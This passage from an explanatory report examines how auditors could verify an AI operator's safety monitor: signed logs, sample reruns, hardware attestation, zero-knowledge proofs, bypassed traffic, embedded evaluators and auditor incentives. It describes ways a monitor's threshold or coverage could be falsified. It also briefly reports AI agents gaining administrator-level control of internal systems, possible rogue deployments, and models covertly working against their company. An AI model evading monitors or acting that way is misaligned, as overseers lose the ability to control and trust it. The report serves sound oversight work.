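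A signature shows who wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record may have been false when the operator wrote it. The auditor therefore has to rerun the monitor on a random sample of the logged conversations and compare the scores. Software can do this without anyone reading the conversations. Suppose the operator logs a threshold of 2.27 but uses 3.57. About 11,400 interactions a day, or 1.1% of the total, would then go unflagged when they should have been flagged. A random sample of 300 interactions has a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

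Two honest runs of the same model can give slightly different results. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the output of language models, addresses this problem. A difference of 0.001 between the logged score and the rerun wouldn't matter much, but it would matter if a conversation logged at 1.5 scored 2.8 on the rerun.

Logs are the best technical method for checking the escalation rule, because they can show when a flag arrived, when somebody opened it and what they decided. They would show, for example, that one reviewer closed 200 flags in ten minutes. But signing a log doesn't make its entries accurate. US Bank's minutes gave a misleading reason for ending its tests below the threshold, and a signed log would have preserved that reason unchanged. The operator should also copy its records to a system that its own AI agents can't reach, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level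 control of some of the company's internal systems.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running, a process called remote attestation. When the monitor starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed monitor.

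Attestation can prove that the agreed monitor started on a particular machine, and it adds fairly little overhead. It also proves the threshold only if the program's fingerprint covers it. Changing the threshold from 2.27 to 3.57 changes the fingerprint if the threshold is part of the measured program, but not if the program reads it from a settings file after it starts. The fingerprint also needs to cover the model's parameters, or the operator could load a cheaper model into an unchanged program.

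The outsider also has to trust that nobody has extracted the signing key. Manufacturers designed these chips largely to protect a customer's data on somebody else's server, but here the operator being checked owns the server and can open it. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel machines, using physical access to the memory and equipment that cost less than $1,000. An operator with such a key could sign a statement about a monitor it wasn't running. Putting the machines in a data centre the operator doesn't control would make this much harder.

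### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographic proofs can replace some of that trust. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the monitor's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. For each conversation, the operator computes the score and a proof that an outsider can check against the fingerprint. An operator that used other parameters or made up the score would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the parameters. It could also cover the comparison with a secret threshold, so that the outsider learns only whether the monitor flagged the conversation and that it applied the threshold correctly.

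In 2025 this was too slow for most uses. *DiFR* reports that one general-purpose system took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. A specialised system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to generate the commitment, which serves as the fingerprint.

Some proofs reported in 2026 are still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for three versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 32 threads of an ordinary processor. With only 16 tokens of text, the average time ranged from 104 seconds for the smallest version to 526 seconds for the largest.

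Specialised systems on graphics processors have improved much faster. *Sable*, published in November 2026, needed 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters. That is 40 to 64 times less than the paper's figure for zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a newer graphics processor. At that rate, a monitor of the same size could read a 1,000-token conversation and prove its score in about 15 to 24 seconds. Proving all of the example's million daily interactions would occupy roughly 180 to 280 such processors continuously, but a single processor could prove the 300 randomly chosen ones that would expose a false threshold in at most two hours.

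Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so the operator might not want to publish them, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could still check them. FlashProve, a rival system, does produce zero-knowledge proofs. *Sable* estimates that FlashProve's overhead per active parameter (one the model uses for a given token) is in the same range as Sable's.

A faster approach is to check only part of each computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network. The same paper reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The operator also has to reveal the parameters along the checked path, and checking one path gives weaker assurance than proving the whole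 calculation. Repeated random checks may still be enough to deter an operator that would lose a large contract if caught.

### Traffic that never reaches the monitor

Even a flawless proof covers only the conversations that the operator submits to the monitor. An operator could run the agreed program on trusted hardware at a threshold of 2.27 and prove every score, but send the monitor only 60% of the traffic. The operator would then catch 46% of harmful interactions, even though every certificate would be valid.

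OpenAI's record suggests that gaps in a monitor's coverage matter at least as much as a false threshold. Its monitors didn't cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach, and customers can avoid its external monitor by using a different interface, neither of which involved a falsified score.

One way to close the gap is to build the system so that the AI can't act without the monitor. The software that runs the AI would refuse each request until it received a signed ticket from the monitor. OpenAI's Control Room, which cuts off research jobs, already works on a related principle, because the system refuses all requests if Control Room fails. An outsider would still need to confirm that every copy of the AI requires a signed ticket. Attestation could help with machines the operator discloses, but not with undisclosed ones.

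An auditor can also compare the monitor's log with records that the operator keeps for other reasons. If the operator billed customers for a million interactions and the log contains 600,000, then 400,000 did not go through that monitor. The operator doesn't bill for its own agents, so for those the auditor would have to compare the log with records of computing time.

A tester can also use planted interactions, which needn't be harmful, to detect traffic that bypasses the monitor. If 10% of the traffic bypasses it at random, 29 planted interactions have a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing from the log, by the same arithmetic as the 29 test cases. But gaps are seldom random and tend to affect a particular product, customer or type of internal job, so the tester has to know every route and plant some interactions on each.

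### People on site

Employees usually know which routes exist. An examiner who had worked at US Bank uncovered its alert caps, which the regulator's earlier reviews of the software had missed. An assessor inside an AI company can read the current settings, watch engineers change them and ask which jobs run without a monitor. Until recently, outsiders had almost no such access.

METR tried a broad outside check in early 2026, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't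 have made them highly robust.

The companies couldn't veto the report, but they could redact information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the exercise without public notice, so an operator that had loosened its threshold could have withdrawn before anyone published the fact. METR acknowledges that, because it depended on the companies' goodwill, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

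METR and Redwood Research came closer to checking a monitor in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had both researchers escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring system, which OpenAI says it has fixed in its production safeguards.

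The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with access to the code can learn things about a monitor that its operator hadn't noticed, but it is weaker as public assurance. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose any redactions. CNA says the researchers hadn't verified the fixes. They also assessed the system as of 21 July or earlier, so their findings don't cover the monitors OpenAI has added since.

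Time also limits what an outsider can check. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack began as a two-day visit and grew to six days. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they rated well below human researchers in judgment and reliability.

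### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. One stated purpose is to verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, which could include a promised flagging threshold.

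Accenture has reasons not to upset Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says the two already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models under that deal. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

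METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics such as David Sacks have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

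The first results show that a developer can still withhold a lot when redactions are limited. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been removed, a right it lacked in the OpenAI pilot. For a threshold, that right could be nearly enough, because an assessor could keep the number secret and still say publicly whether it matched the agreed one.

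Companies have some reason to be cautious about sharing their thresholds with an outside assessor, because an assessor that knew several operators' thresholds would be an attractive target for attackers. METR has disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

### OpenAI's November agreements

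OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on 16 November, named four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research, with a team of six for four months, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed.
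- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

A second, broader METR review of OpenAI's monitors is the assessment most directly relevant to thresholds. OpenAI had agreed to it only preliminarily, because the two sides hadn't settled its scope. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An outsider would need that check to know whether OpenAI is keeping to a threshold it promised.

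Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. For example, if an engineer mentioned that the monitor had been off since Tuesday, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence from the logs before publishing that.

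Assessors have limited access to OpenAI's staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

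Former staff consider the terms a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mowshowitz quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired and who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. In his summary, they argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, given the public promise. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired the researchers for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. The three may therefore have a grievance, but the published terms support their complaint about limited access. Employees who remember the dismissals may be reluctant to tell an assessor anything awkward.

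### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access can still report what its client wants to hear. The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

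The experiment covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds and reviews evaluations of development programmes. The other 240 plants continued as before, but for 233 of them the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of the auditor's readings.
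- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. This is the most encouraging result for AI audits because it suggests that honest measurement can change a company's behavior as well as its audit reports.

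The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign at random, and any of them could sample a chimney. Few organisations can currently assess a frontier developer's monitor, and each needs weeks to learn how a company's systems work, so random assignment would waste some of that knowledge.

The payment system would be easier to copy. Illinois forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor hired by the developer still has a reason to be lenient if it wants next year's contract. A central pool that both hired and paid the auditor would remove that reason. Rechecks would cost even less. A second team could repeat 20 randomly chosen cases from the first team's test and compare the results, without the first team knowing in advance which 20.
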